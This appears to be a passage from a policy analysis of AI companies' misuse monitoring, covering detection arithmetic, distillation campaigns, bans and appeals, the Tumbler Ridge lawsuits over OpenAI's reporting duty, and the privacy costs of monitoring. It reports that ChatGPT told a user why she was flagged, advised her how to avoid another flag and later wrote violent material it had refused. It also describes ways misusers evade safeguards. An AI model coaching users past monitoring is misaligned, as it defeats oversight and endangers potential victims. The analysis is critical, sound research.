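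Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published an estimate of the misuse it missed. The closest thing is Anthropic's search of 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. The search found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science rather than misuse, but some had notable potential for both beneficial and harmful use. The search is better evidence than a list of selected cases because it covers a defined group over a defined period. But Anthropic didn't say how many accounts it searched or how many efforts it might have missed.

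According to Anthropic's figures, about a tenth of the appeals in the first half of 2026 succeeded. This gives outsiders some evidence about innocent people the company banned, though many of them may never have appealed. It doesn't help estimate how many guilty people kept their accounts.

Companies discover some misuse only after missing it for a time. In May 2026 Anthropic found that a researcher in an unsupported region had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. In another case, a Chinese company ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as real people. At least 25,000 users talked to these characters during two weeks in April. The company's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing product, and no single conversation revealed the fraud.

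Tests could help estimate how much misuse monitoring catches. A company could ask testers to pose as misusers on ordinary accounts, without telling its monitoring staff, and count how many the staff caught. This would give a real detection rate, but only for the testers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind uses red teams, which attack a system to find its flaws. It recommends giving these teams extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because a real attacker might put in much more effort than the testers. Such tests can measure how hard it is to get dangerous help from a model, but Shah and colleagues say more research is needed to relate this to the overall risk.

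### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when it searches for something rare. Suppose 1,000 of a service's 100 million users plan serious harm, and a classifier flags 90 percent of them and 0.1 percent of everyone else. It would correctly flag 900 people and wrongly flag about 100,000, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right. Statisticians call this a base-rate problem because the result depends heavily on how common such users are.

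Suppose people then review every flag, keeping 90 percent of the true ones and clearing 99 percent of the false ones. That leaves 810 planners and about 1,000 innocent users, so about 45 percent of the remaining flags are right. This large improvement would take about nine people working full-time for a year, at ten minutes per flag. The other 190 planners would not be caught, 100 because the classifier missed them and 90 because the reviewers cleared them.

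The next table keeps the same classifier and reviewers and changes only the number of planners.

| Planners among 100 million users | True and false flags from the classifier | Share that are right | True and false flags after review | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 and about 100,000 | 0.09% | 81 and about 1,000 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 900 and about 100,000 | 0.9% | 810 and about 1,000 | 45% |
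| 100,000 | 90,000 and about 99,900 | 47% | 81,000 and about 1,000 | 99% |

On these numbers, monitoring works far better against common kinds of misuse, which may include fraud, than against rare ones such as planning a biological attack. This is a problem because governments worry most about the rare kinds. A company might still accept many more false alarms for each real case it catches when the possible harm is a mass killing.

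The percentages here are invented, and the real ones could be much better or worse. A company can also make its alerts more accurate by combining several signals before a person reviews them. A suspicious request from a verified hospital researcher is less worrying than the same request from a week-old account using a hidden connection. Even the banking regulators whose rules Feldman and colleagues take as their model accept that perfect automated detection is impossible, and they treat an alert as a reason to investigate.

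Other omissions make the example too optimistic. It treats screening as a one-time event, but companies screen continuously. If the classifier wrongly flagged a different 0.1 percent of innocent users every month, it would flag about 1.2 million in a year. Reviewers may also repeat the classifier's mistakes, since a harmless conversation that it flags may look dangerous to a person too. And the 90 percent catch rate would probably fall as misusers learned what gets people banned. They can spread harmful work over several accounts or models, so that no company sees enough of it to be alarmed.

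The example also counts a flag as a success even if it comes after the crime. Shah and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which monitoring includes responding in time to prevent severe harm. Even an early and correct flag may not prevent harm. OpenAI banned an account months before its owner carried out the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada. Finally, the arithmetic leaves out what the 1,000 innocent users lose.

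### Banned users who come back

A ban protects people only if the user can't easily get another account. The best evidence on this comes from a different kind of abuse, the mass copying of models through distillation. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing it to Claude without permission. According to Anthropic, they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million requests and answers with Claude.

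It is debatable whether copying a model counts as misuse in the same sense as hacking or fraud. Anthropic argues that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards and could help people build weapons or attack computers. It also has a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying its product, and Fortune (2026) raised the question of where standard industry practice begins. Either way, the campaigns are a good test of account controls, because the copiers had to get past the same sign-up checks as a fraudster or hacker.

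Those checks didn't keep the copiers out. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the copiers went through resellers who ran large networks of false accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. On average, each of the 24,000 accounts completed nearly 700 exchanges.

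After these discoveries, Anthropic tightened verification for the account types most often abused, including education, security research and start-up accounts. In September 2026 it disclosed more campaigns, several of them much larger.

| Developer accused | Exchanges disclosed in February 2026 | Exchanges disclosed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
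| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days |

The figures can't show how fast copying grew, because they cover different periods and the larger ones may partly reflect better detection. Still, the earlier bans and publicity failed to stop DeepSeek and Moonshot. Even a mass ban may achieve little. After Anthropic closed a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its requests to a second group.

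Anthropic did better at finding the campaigns than at keeping the copiers out. It linked accounts through shared payment methods, network addresses and coordinated timing, and it found MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Anthropic now tries to trace a whole network of accounts to one organisation and act against all of it, rather than ban accounts one at a time. Since September it has also said it requires proof of identity from accounts that show signs of resale or use from unsupported countries.

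These successes may not carry over to other misuse. Copying a model takes millions of answers, and that volume creates a pattern. Someone planning a violent attack may need only a few answers, which leaves much less to detect, and if banned, they would need only one new account to continue.

Identity checks also fail when someone misuses a model through another customer's access. In spring 2026 a French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign of attacks on European political parties and media organisations entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. The requests appeared in the company's records as coming from the keys' rightful owners, so verifying those owners more thoroughly would have made no difference.

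### Deterrence, delay and warnings

Counting bans may understate the value of monitoring, which could also deter some misusers, slow down others and let companies warn potential victims. Deterrence is the hardest of these effects to measure, because people who are deterred leave no record of attempted misuse, and a company can't distinguish them from people who never intended any.

Two cases suggest that safeguards do discourage determined users. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities but gave up after the model's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model, which they thought had weaker safeguards. The bird flu researcher used only the weakest class of Claude models, because Anthropic's biology classifiers block such work on the stronger ones. Anthropic judges that the weaker models gave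 mostly clerical help. In both cases, filters that blocked answers seem to have mattered more than the fear of a ban.

Bans alone can keep users out only briefly. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to study changes that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists in unsupported regions covert access to AI models. Anthropic stresses that it isn't accusing the scientists in its biology cases of intending harm. It banned the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks that hid where the requests came from. The operator was back within days and later routed biology requests to more permissive models.

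Feldman and colleagues argue that bans stop deterring misuse if users can immediately move to another supplier. They add that a supplier may hesitate to ban a customer for fear of losing business to a competitor. Michael Flossman, who leads OpenAI's threat intelligence team, told Parameter that misusers "routinely jump between models" for small gains in speed or automation. Someone who already uses several models loses less when one company closes their account.

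There is better evidence that monitoring helps warn others. In 2025 OpenAI found hackers using ChatGPT to develop malware it called ScopeCreep, a case it included in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). In a passage reproduced by the security site CISO2CISO, OpenAI said it had caught the operation in what looked like its early stages and that industry partners had taken down the online store of malicious code. It thought this might have limited the damage. The hackers had used AI to work faster, which exposed their malware to a company that could warn others.

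A company that detects misuse can also warn other companies that each see only part of the operation. The dating apps used Claude for conversation, another company's model to suggest replies, and a third model to make pictures. Anthropic shared its findings with the other AI companies involved and told Apple and Google how the apps had evaded their reviews.

AI may shorten the useful life of some of these warnings. When a security product recognised malware from the suspected Russian spies in Anthropic's September report, their AI agents automatically rewrote and retested it until the product no longer recognised it. A published description of the old version would then not protect anyone against the new one. A warning that hackers are already inside a particular network remains useful even if they rewrite their malware, as long as it reaches the victim before the hackers have taken what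 they came for.

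## What must a company do after it flags a dangerous user?

A company that finds malware can warn the businesses under attack, but when a user seems likely to hurt people, the company may not know who the victims would be. The obvious choice is to tell the police. US law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they find, but it is unsettled whether an AI company must report a user who may be planning violence. A federal court in California now faces that question in lawsuits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

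### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who later carried out a school shooting in Canada, for "furtherance of violent activities", according to the Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). Human reviewers considered whether the account broke OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it. After the shooting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not seen the "credible and imminent planning" that its threshold for reporting required.

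OpenAI employees debated whether to refer the account to the police, as CGTN (2026) reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. The people now suing OpenAI allege that two employees who reviewed the account thought Van Rootselaar posed a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, as McIntyre reported in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (2026). British Columbia alleges that OpenAI's leadership rejected this advice, but no court has tested either claim.

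Van Rootselaar returned to ChatGPT with a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who come back, but O'Leary wrote that the company discovered this account only after the shooter's name became public. It then shared the account with the police. Vennavally-Rao (2026) reports in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* that OpenAI has not answered a reporter's question about whether its systems ever flagged the second account.

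On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that police said she had also injured about 25 people.

Most of what the public knows about the conversations comes from Mark Follman of *Mother Jones* magazine, who reviewed "significant portions" of both accounts. He reported that ChatGPT explained to Van Rootselaar why OpenAI had flagged the first account, advised her on how to avoid another flag, and sometimes produced violent material that it had at first refused to write. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively. It told the court that ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and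 recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

### OpenAI's new rule

An older OpenAI post, *Helping people when they need it most*, said the company "may" contact the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. By April 2026 the wording was firmer. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) said that OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk" to others, even if the user hasn't discussed a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered that account today.

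It isn't clear when the rule changed. In a letter dated 26 February 2026, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had worked on new criteria "several months ago", but the company didn't answer when Global News asked for the date. The date matters because, if OpenAI loosened its criteria before the shooting, it could have rechecked the accounts it had already banned, including Van Rootselaar's. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, later said OpenAI would review old cases under the new standard. The company did not specifically confirm this, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

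OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, as Rijo reported in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). It didn't publish how many led to arrests, which countries they went to or how the total compared with earlier quarters. A safety report due in early 2027 may fill some of these gaps, but OpenAI will choose which figures to include. Anthropic also told police about two conversations within six weeks without having published a threshold for doing so, according to Brinsa's *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026).

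### Lawsuits and government action

By November 2026, OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, faced 41 lawsuits from victims' families, survivors, the province of British Columbia and the local school district. Altman had apologised in April for not alerting the police, as Turki reported in *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (2026). Settlement talks had also failed, and the province's premier, David Eby, blamed 30 new lawsuits on OpenAI's decision to walk away from mediation, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

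British Columbia announced its own suit in San Francisco on 21 September. The province argues that OpenAI negligently failed to notify the police and had inadequate protections for users and the public. Any money the province wins would support the town and help pay for a new school, as Weichel reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026).

OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia, where many witnesses and records are. The individual plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the account worked in California. In November OpenAI added that it had no duty to warn the police, and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. On 7 December it again asked for dismissal. The court had not yet decided whether OpenAI had a duty to report.

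The plaintiffs did win a dispute over secrecy. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the conversations entirely sealed and ordered court filings about them to be released on 8 December with narrow redactions. The parties still had to propose how much of the complete chat logs to keep secret. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) noted that neither the Canadian police nor the province had asked for secrecy.

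In September, British Columbia's attorney general asked Canada's federal government to amend the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to iNFOnews.ca's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). The province cannot make this change itself because criminal law is a federal matter.

The province's privacy commissioner, an independent regulator, had meanwhile asked OpenAI about its policies and ChatGPT's interactions with the shooter. When OpenAI didn't comply, the commissioner opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to provide the information. OpenAI has asked the B.C. Supreme Court to review the order, as paNOW's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reported at the end of October.

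### Three possible rules

Lawmakers or courts could let the company decide whether to report a user, require it to report imminent threats, or require it to report any reasonable suspicion. These rules would have treated the account from June 2025 differently.

| Rule | When the company must report | The account banned in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No duty | Never, though it may choose to | OpenAI could ban the user and tell nobody |
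| Duty to report imminent threats | When it believes a user is likely to commit serious violence soon | Unclear, because OpenAI saw no imminent plan but some staff reportedly wanted to tell the police |
| Duty to report suspicion | When it has reason to suspect that a user is planning violence | OpenAI would probably have had to report it |

A rule limited to imminent threats could fail even when a company applies it correctly. The shooting came about eight months after the ban, so OpenAI may have been right in June that no attack was about to happen. OpenAI's current policy still uses the word "imminent", but O'Leary wrote that the policy would cover this account, which suggests that OpenAI now interprets the word loosely. A law could avoid this problem by covering any serious and credible threat and letting the police judge how soon it might be carried out.

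### The duty of therapists

The plaintiffs' closest legal precedent comes from psychotherapy. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at the University of California, Berkeley, told a psychologist that he intended to kill a woman the psychologist could easily identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who briefly detained Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her.

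In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps. A later California statute limited therapists' liability to cases in which a patient has made a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

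Mark Stacey, whose wife died in the school shooting, argues that OpenAI owed a duty like a therapist's because Van Rootselaar and some other users relied on ChatGPT much as they would on a therapist, McIntyre reported. OpenAI responds that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether a court should recognise a new duty for a different kind of relationship. American courts generally don't hold people responsible for failing to stop someone else's crime, but they make exceptions for some relationships, and the therapist's duty began as one of these exceptions.

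The comparison is partly apt, because people tell chatbots things they would otherwise tell only a therapist. But a therapist knows who the patient is, is trained to assess danger and usually sees the patient more than once. OpenAI's reviewers see a small fraction of the conversations of hundreds of millions of users, and may have only an email address for a user whose conversations they review.

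Even if a court accepted the comparison to therapists, it might not help the plaintiffs much. Public accounts of the June 2025 conversations describe scenarios of gun violence but don't identify an intended victim. If there was none, even a licensed therapist might not have been liable under California's rule. The Tarasoff case also shows that reporting someone to the police may not prevent harm, because the police there received a report and released the man.

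### The duty to report child abuse material

Federal law is much clearer about child sexual abuse material. An online service that learns of apparent material of this kind must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearinghouse, and faces fines if it knowingly and wilfully fails to. NCMEC reviews the reports and passes them to law enforcement, as OpenAI explains in its report on child safety.

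OpenAI made 126,597 of these reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. Its quarterly average was roughly 300 times the 200 or so referrals it made from July to September. There are probably fewer offenders than reports, because OpenAI may submit several reports about one user or one image.

Companies can report abuse material in large numbers because possessing it is itself a crime, and a reviewer can often recognise it without guessing what the user will do next. But a novelist, a frightened student and a future killer may all describe a school shooting, and the description is usually legal. A duty to report every suspicion of violence would therefore set the same low threshold as for abuse material, with much weaker evidence. The clearinghouse would be easier to copy than the reporting duty. Specialists could examine reports from all AI companies,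 discard the weak ones and send the rest to the right police force.

The federal law requires a service to report the abuse material it finds but not to search for it, so a service that looks less has less to report. The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits could create the same incentive. Their negligence claim is strong partly because OpenAI flagged the account and people reviewed it, and a company that never looked would have had no flag to act on. If courts punish companies only for failing to act on a flag, the safest legal strategy may be to flag fewer users.

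Lawmakers could require companies to monitor users as well as report dangerous ones. But US courts might then treat the companies as agents of the government, whose searches can require a warrant. Alternatively, an auditor could check that a company hasn't weakened its detection to avoid reporting.

### The case for telling the police

A banned user may still have weapons and violent intentions, and can open another account. Van Rootselaar did so after losing her first. According to OpenAI, she later complained about updates to ChatGPT and wrote that she would use a different AI model, and her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 percent. A ban covers only one company's product, but the police can act on a report whichever product the person uses. They can also talk to the family or find out whether there are guns in the house, which OpenAI cannot do.

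British Columbia argues in its lawsuit that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the shooting. This is possible but far from certain. Van Rootselaar had a history of mental health contacts with police, according to Newsday. Officers who knew her might have taken a report about violent conversations as evidence that the danger was real, or they might have treated it as another mental health call. Still, OpenAI had information that the police lacked, and sharing it would have taken very little effort.

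### The case against reporting on suspicion

The argument against a low threshold is that it would cover too many people. About 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, according to IET's *OpenAI reveals data on ChatGPT users showing signs of crisis*. That is about 1.2 million of roughly 800 million weekly users. Suicidal users aren't necessarily a danger to anyone else, and OpenAI said in its older post that it didn't refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy. But Follman found material about both self-harm and violence to others in Van Rootselaar's accounts, so reviewers can't set aside every conversation about suicide.

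The people who review flagged conversations may not have time to look closely. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages. If the law fined OpenAI for each report it failed to make but not for needless ones, the company would have good reason to send doubtful cases to the police. Because few users are planning violence, most of those reports could concern innocent people.

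A company's report can lead to the detention of someone who may be innocent, as in the case that OpenAI cites as a success. Authorities in Brazil accused a 36-year-old farmer of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had passed information to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's justice ministry. The Brazilian authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

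If the accusation is true, OpenAI may have saved a child's life. The man's lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The objection about the missing replies is reasonable whether or not he is guilty, because investigators need both sides of a conversation to tell a plan from a story the chatbot was helping to write. Any duty to report should therefore require the company to send the relevant exchange in full.

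A low reporting threshold could also discourage people from asking for help. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts might say nothing if they expected a visit from the police, and ChatGPT could not then direct them to a doctor. As with deterrence, nobody can count the people who stay silent. Therapists have worked under a duty to protect for decades without patients abandoning therapy, so a narrow duty may do little damage, but a duty to report suspicion alone would affect far more conversations.

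OpenAI also faces legal pressure to protect users' privacy. Two users have filed a proposed class action alleging that it misled them about privacy and let "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. With a clear reporting rule, users would at least know when a private conversation might reach the police.

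### A failure of monitoring or of the product?

The lawsuits treat the shooting as a failure of both monitoring and the product. The alleged monitoring failure came after OpenAI's systems had found the account and people had read it. The company told nobody outside and then missed the user's return. The monitoring argument supports a duty to report and better methods of keeping banned users out.

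The product argument is about what ChatGPT wrote. Corley said a central issue was "ChatGPT's responses to an individual who identified herself as a minor" with mental health problems. British Columbia alleges that ChatGPT had a documented history of validating users in crisis and producing prohibited content. If that is right, OpenAI should have changed the model or tested it better before release, whether or not anyone flagged this user. Because the claim concerns the company's own product rather than a duty to stop someone else's crime, it doesn't depend on treating OpenAI like a therapist, and it could also apply to a company that does no monitoring.

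The product claim may be harder to prove. The plaintiffs would have to connect particular answers to the shooting, and OpenAI can point to the refusals and to her stated plan to use another model. But the refusals may hurt OpenAI's defence of its monitoring. If many of the 1,800 refusals concerned violence, OpenAI could have used them to find a dangerous user, particularly one it had already banned. The published total doesn't show how many concerned violence or came from the second account.

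OpenAI has responded to both criticisms. Besides loosening its rule on referrals, it announced in October that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, offer teenagers less practical information about weapons, and be able to end a chat when a user remains fixated on hurting someone. Outsiders will need access to judge whether these changes work. paNOW's *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026) reported that Solomon said in March he would ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute to examine OpenAI's model. The institute could test how ChatGPT responds to a distressed user over a long conversation, but it would need OpenAI's internal records to check whether reviewers' warnings reach someone with the authority to call the police.

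## What does monitoring cost the people who are monitored?

Most of the people an AI company monitors have done nothing wrong, and monitoring can harm them in four ways. Outsiders may see their identity documents or conversations. The company may ban them by mistake. Users may avoid subjects they fear will look suspicious, and some can't pass an identity check because they lack the right document. Exposure to outsiders is the best documented of these harms. The evidence for self-censorship comes mainly from an encyclopedia and a search engine rather than chatbots.

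### Stolen identity documents

Identity checks create collections of documents that are valuable to thieves. In October 2025 the messaging platform Discord disclosed that hackers had broken into a company it used for customer support. It soon confirmed that the hackers might have photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*. The hackers claimed to have more than 2 million such photos, which Discord disputed.

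Users had sent the photos to appeal decisions about their age. Proton, a company that sells privacy software, reported that Discord blamed a contractor called 5CA, which denied handling government IDs for Discord or being hacked. 5CA conceded that human error might have played a part. A user who had sent a passport photo therefore couldn't easily find out which company had lost it.

An outside company, Persona, also holds Claude users' documents. Anthropic calls itself the "data controller", the legal term for the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, so it can't simply pass responsibility to Persona. Anthropic tells users that it uses their verification data only to confirm who they are, but its contract also allows Persona to use the data to improve fraud prevention. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) notes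 that users have also criticised Persona's retention policies and its ties to Peter Thiel, who invested in both companies.

How long a company keeps the documents largely determines how much a thief can take. Fortune (2026) reported that Discord later tested a different age check on a small number of users and said it could store their information for up to seven days. A thief who broke into such a system would get at most a week's documents rather than several years' worth. The loss would still be serious for those users, because they couldn't replace a scan of their face the way they could replace a passport.

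### Conversations in court

Conversations can reveal more than a passport does, and US courts have made OpenAI keep them and hand them over. The New York Times and other publishers are suing the company for copyright infringement. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in the case, ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. The obligation lasted until late September.

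The publishers also asked to read 120 million of the logs, and OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed. In October 2025 OpenAI tried to limit this to conversations that a search linked to the publishers' work. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order in January 2026 (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026). Stein found that even chats unrelated to the publishers' articles might be relevant, because they could help OpenAI argue that its use of the articles was fair.

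OpenAI had drawn the chats at random from the two years ending in November 2024. Business, education and API customers were exempt, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), so the burden fell on individual users. Whitford and Rubenfeld's *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million chats.

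Stein thought three safeguards protected users well enough: OpenAI would produce only a sample of its tens of billions of logs, it would remove identifying details, and a court order would limit who could see what remained. He also considered users' privacy interests weaker than those of people whose phone calls are secretly recorded, because users "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI, as the law firm Pearl Cohen quoted him. That is narrowly true, but someone who asks ChatGPT about a rash hasn't chosen to let a newspaper's lawyers read the question.

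Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) objected that nobody had asked or notified the users, and doubted that removing names would keep the chats private. That doubt is reasonable, since a conversation that mentions an unusual illness, a job and a small town may identify someone even without a name. Still, the lawyers had no obvious reason to look for particular users, and the court order restricted what they could do with anything they found.

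ChatGPT saves conversations so that users can return to them, and OpenAI would hold billions of logs even if it never looked for misuse. Monitoring adds to users' exposure mainly by giving companies a reason to keep records that users want deleted, such as the flagged Claude conversations that Anthropic stores for up to two years.

When a court considered a named user's chats in the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI cited the Stored Communications Act, a federal law that restricts the disclosure of electronic communications. Judge Corley ruled that OpenAI hadn't shown that the act applies to ChatGPT, CP24 reported. She also refused the plaintiffs' request to redact material about "potential minor sexual content". The public interest in a mass killer's conversations is exceptional, so the ruling may do little harm to ordinary users' privacy. But if other judges agree with her about the act, users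 will lose a protection that many probably assume they have.

Governments appear to ask for far fewer conversations than the publishers did. From July to December 2025, Anthropic received two official demands for the content of users' chats, covering eight accounts, and provided data in response to both. It also received 20 demands for other account information and provided data in response to seven.

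### Bans after a Russian passport

In October 2026, Claude users complained that Anthropic had suspended their accounts immediately after they verified their identity with a Russian passport. One was a Russian citizen living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Claude is officially available, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026). Anthropic had charged him for his subscription two days before suspending his account. Users with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia described similar problems.

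One user in Georgia published what he said was a letter from Anthropic's security team. The team wrote that its systems had found "a large number of signals" of violations and that staff had confirmed them, but didn't say what the violations were. Another user appealed without success and could only export his old chats.

Anthropic had not commented on the complaints by the end of October. Its published list of supported regions doesn't mention nationality. As Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) stressed, nobody has independently verified that a passport alone caused any of the bans. Anthropic's help page lists four reasons the company may ban someone after verification: repeated violations of its usage policy, creating an account from an unsupported location, breaking its terms of service, and being under 18. Some users with Chinese passports passed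 the check, although Claude isn't available in China either. This counts against the theory that Anthropic bans everyone whose passport comes from an unsupported country.

Some users may have been banned because of who employed them. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic excludes employees of companies registered in unsupported regions, even if the employees live elsewhere. A Russian in New Zealand who worked remotely for a Moscow firm would be breaking the rules, perhaps without realising it. Meduza didn't report who employed the users, so this is a guess.

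People inside Russia had begun reporting bans on 1 October. They included Roman Maresov, the head of e-commerce at the Russian technology company Yandex, and a customer who had paid $200 a month for more than a year, according to The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026). Those bans fit Anthropic's published rule on location. The complaint from New Zealand is stronger evidence of wrongful exclusion, because the user appears to have been somewhere the rule allows. Anthropic may have had a good reason to suspend him, but he couldn't correct a mistake without knowing the reason.

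### How many bans are wrong?

Appeals are the best available clue to how many bans are wrongful. Anthropic (2025) reported reversing 1,500 bans after 36,000 appeals in the second half of 2024. The success rate stayed near 3 percent through 2025, then rose sharply in the first half of 2026.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
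| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose about eightfold and reversals about 25-fold. The totals don't show whether Anthropic made more mistakes as it banned more accounts or became more willing to correct them.

The number of innocent people affected is very uncertain. A low estimate is 42,000, the number of accounts that Anthropic (2026) restored after appeals. If Anthropic was wrong about the other banned accounts as often as it was about those that were appealed, the number would be about 1.2 million. That is probably too high, because innocent people have more reason to appeal and resellers may have run many of the banned accounts in bulk. But 42,000 may be too low, because only about 3.5 percent of bans were appealed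 and Anthropic judged those appeals itself.

The figures would be much more useful if Anthropic broke them down by the reason for the ban. It reports mistaken bans for suspected hacking in the same total as mistaken judgements about someone's location, though the two have different causes. An outside auditor could also re-examine a random sample of bans, including those nobody appealed.

### People without the right papers

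Some people can't prove who they are even when a company gives them the chance. The World Bank estimated in 2023 that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity. The number of them who use a leading chatbot is probably far smaller, because many are children or live in poor areas with limited internet access. Anthropic's rules may also exclude people who do have documents, because it doesn't accept temporary paper IDs or digital licences. An asylum seeker may have only a temporary paper ID, and a driver may have a digital licence but no current plastic one.

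The harm is limited while Anthropic checks only some users and lets those who fail contact its staff, but it would be much greater if a law required the check for everyone. It also grows as people depend more on AI for work, because a freelance programmer who can't pass the check may have to compete with others who can.

Having a valid document doesn't guarantee access either. Since 2025 Anthropic has barred companies more than 50 percent owned by firms based in unsupported regions, wherever the companies operate. An export-control directive went further and barred all foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos, even inside the United States, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The ban would have covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The directive led Anthropic to withdraw both models from all users in June 2026,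 and the government relaxed the controls two weeks later.

That episode suggests a danger in collecting everyone's nationality. If Anthropic had held a verified passport for every user, it could have kept the models running for Americans and cut off everyone else for as long as the ban lasted. The government would then have faced less pressure from American customers to lift the ban.

### What people stop asking

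The best-known study of online self-censorship is Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016). In June 2013, newspapers revealed, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the US National Security Agency was collecting internet users' data on a huge scale. Penney compared monthly visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as car bombs and al-Qaeda, before and after this news, from January 2012 to August 2014. He chose the subjects from keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media.

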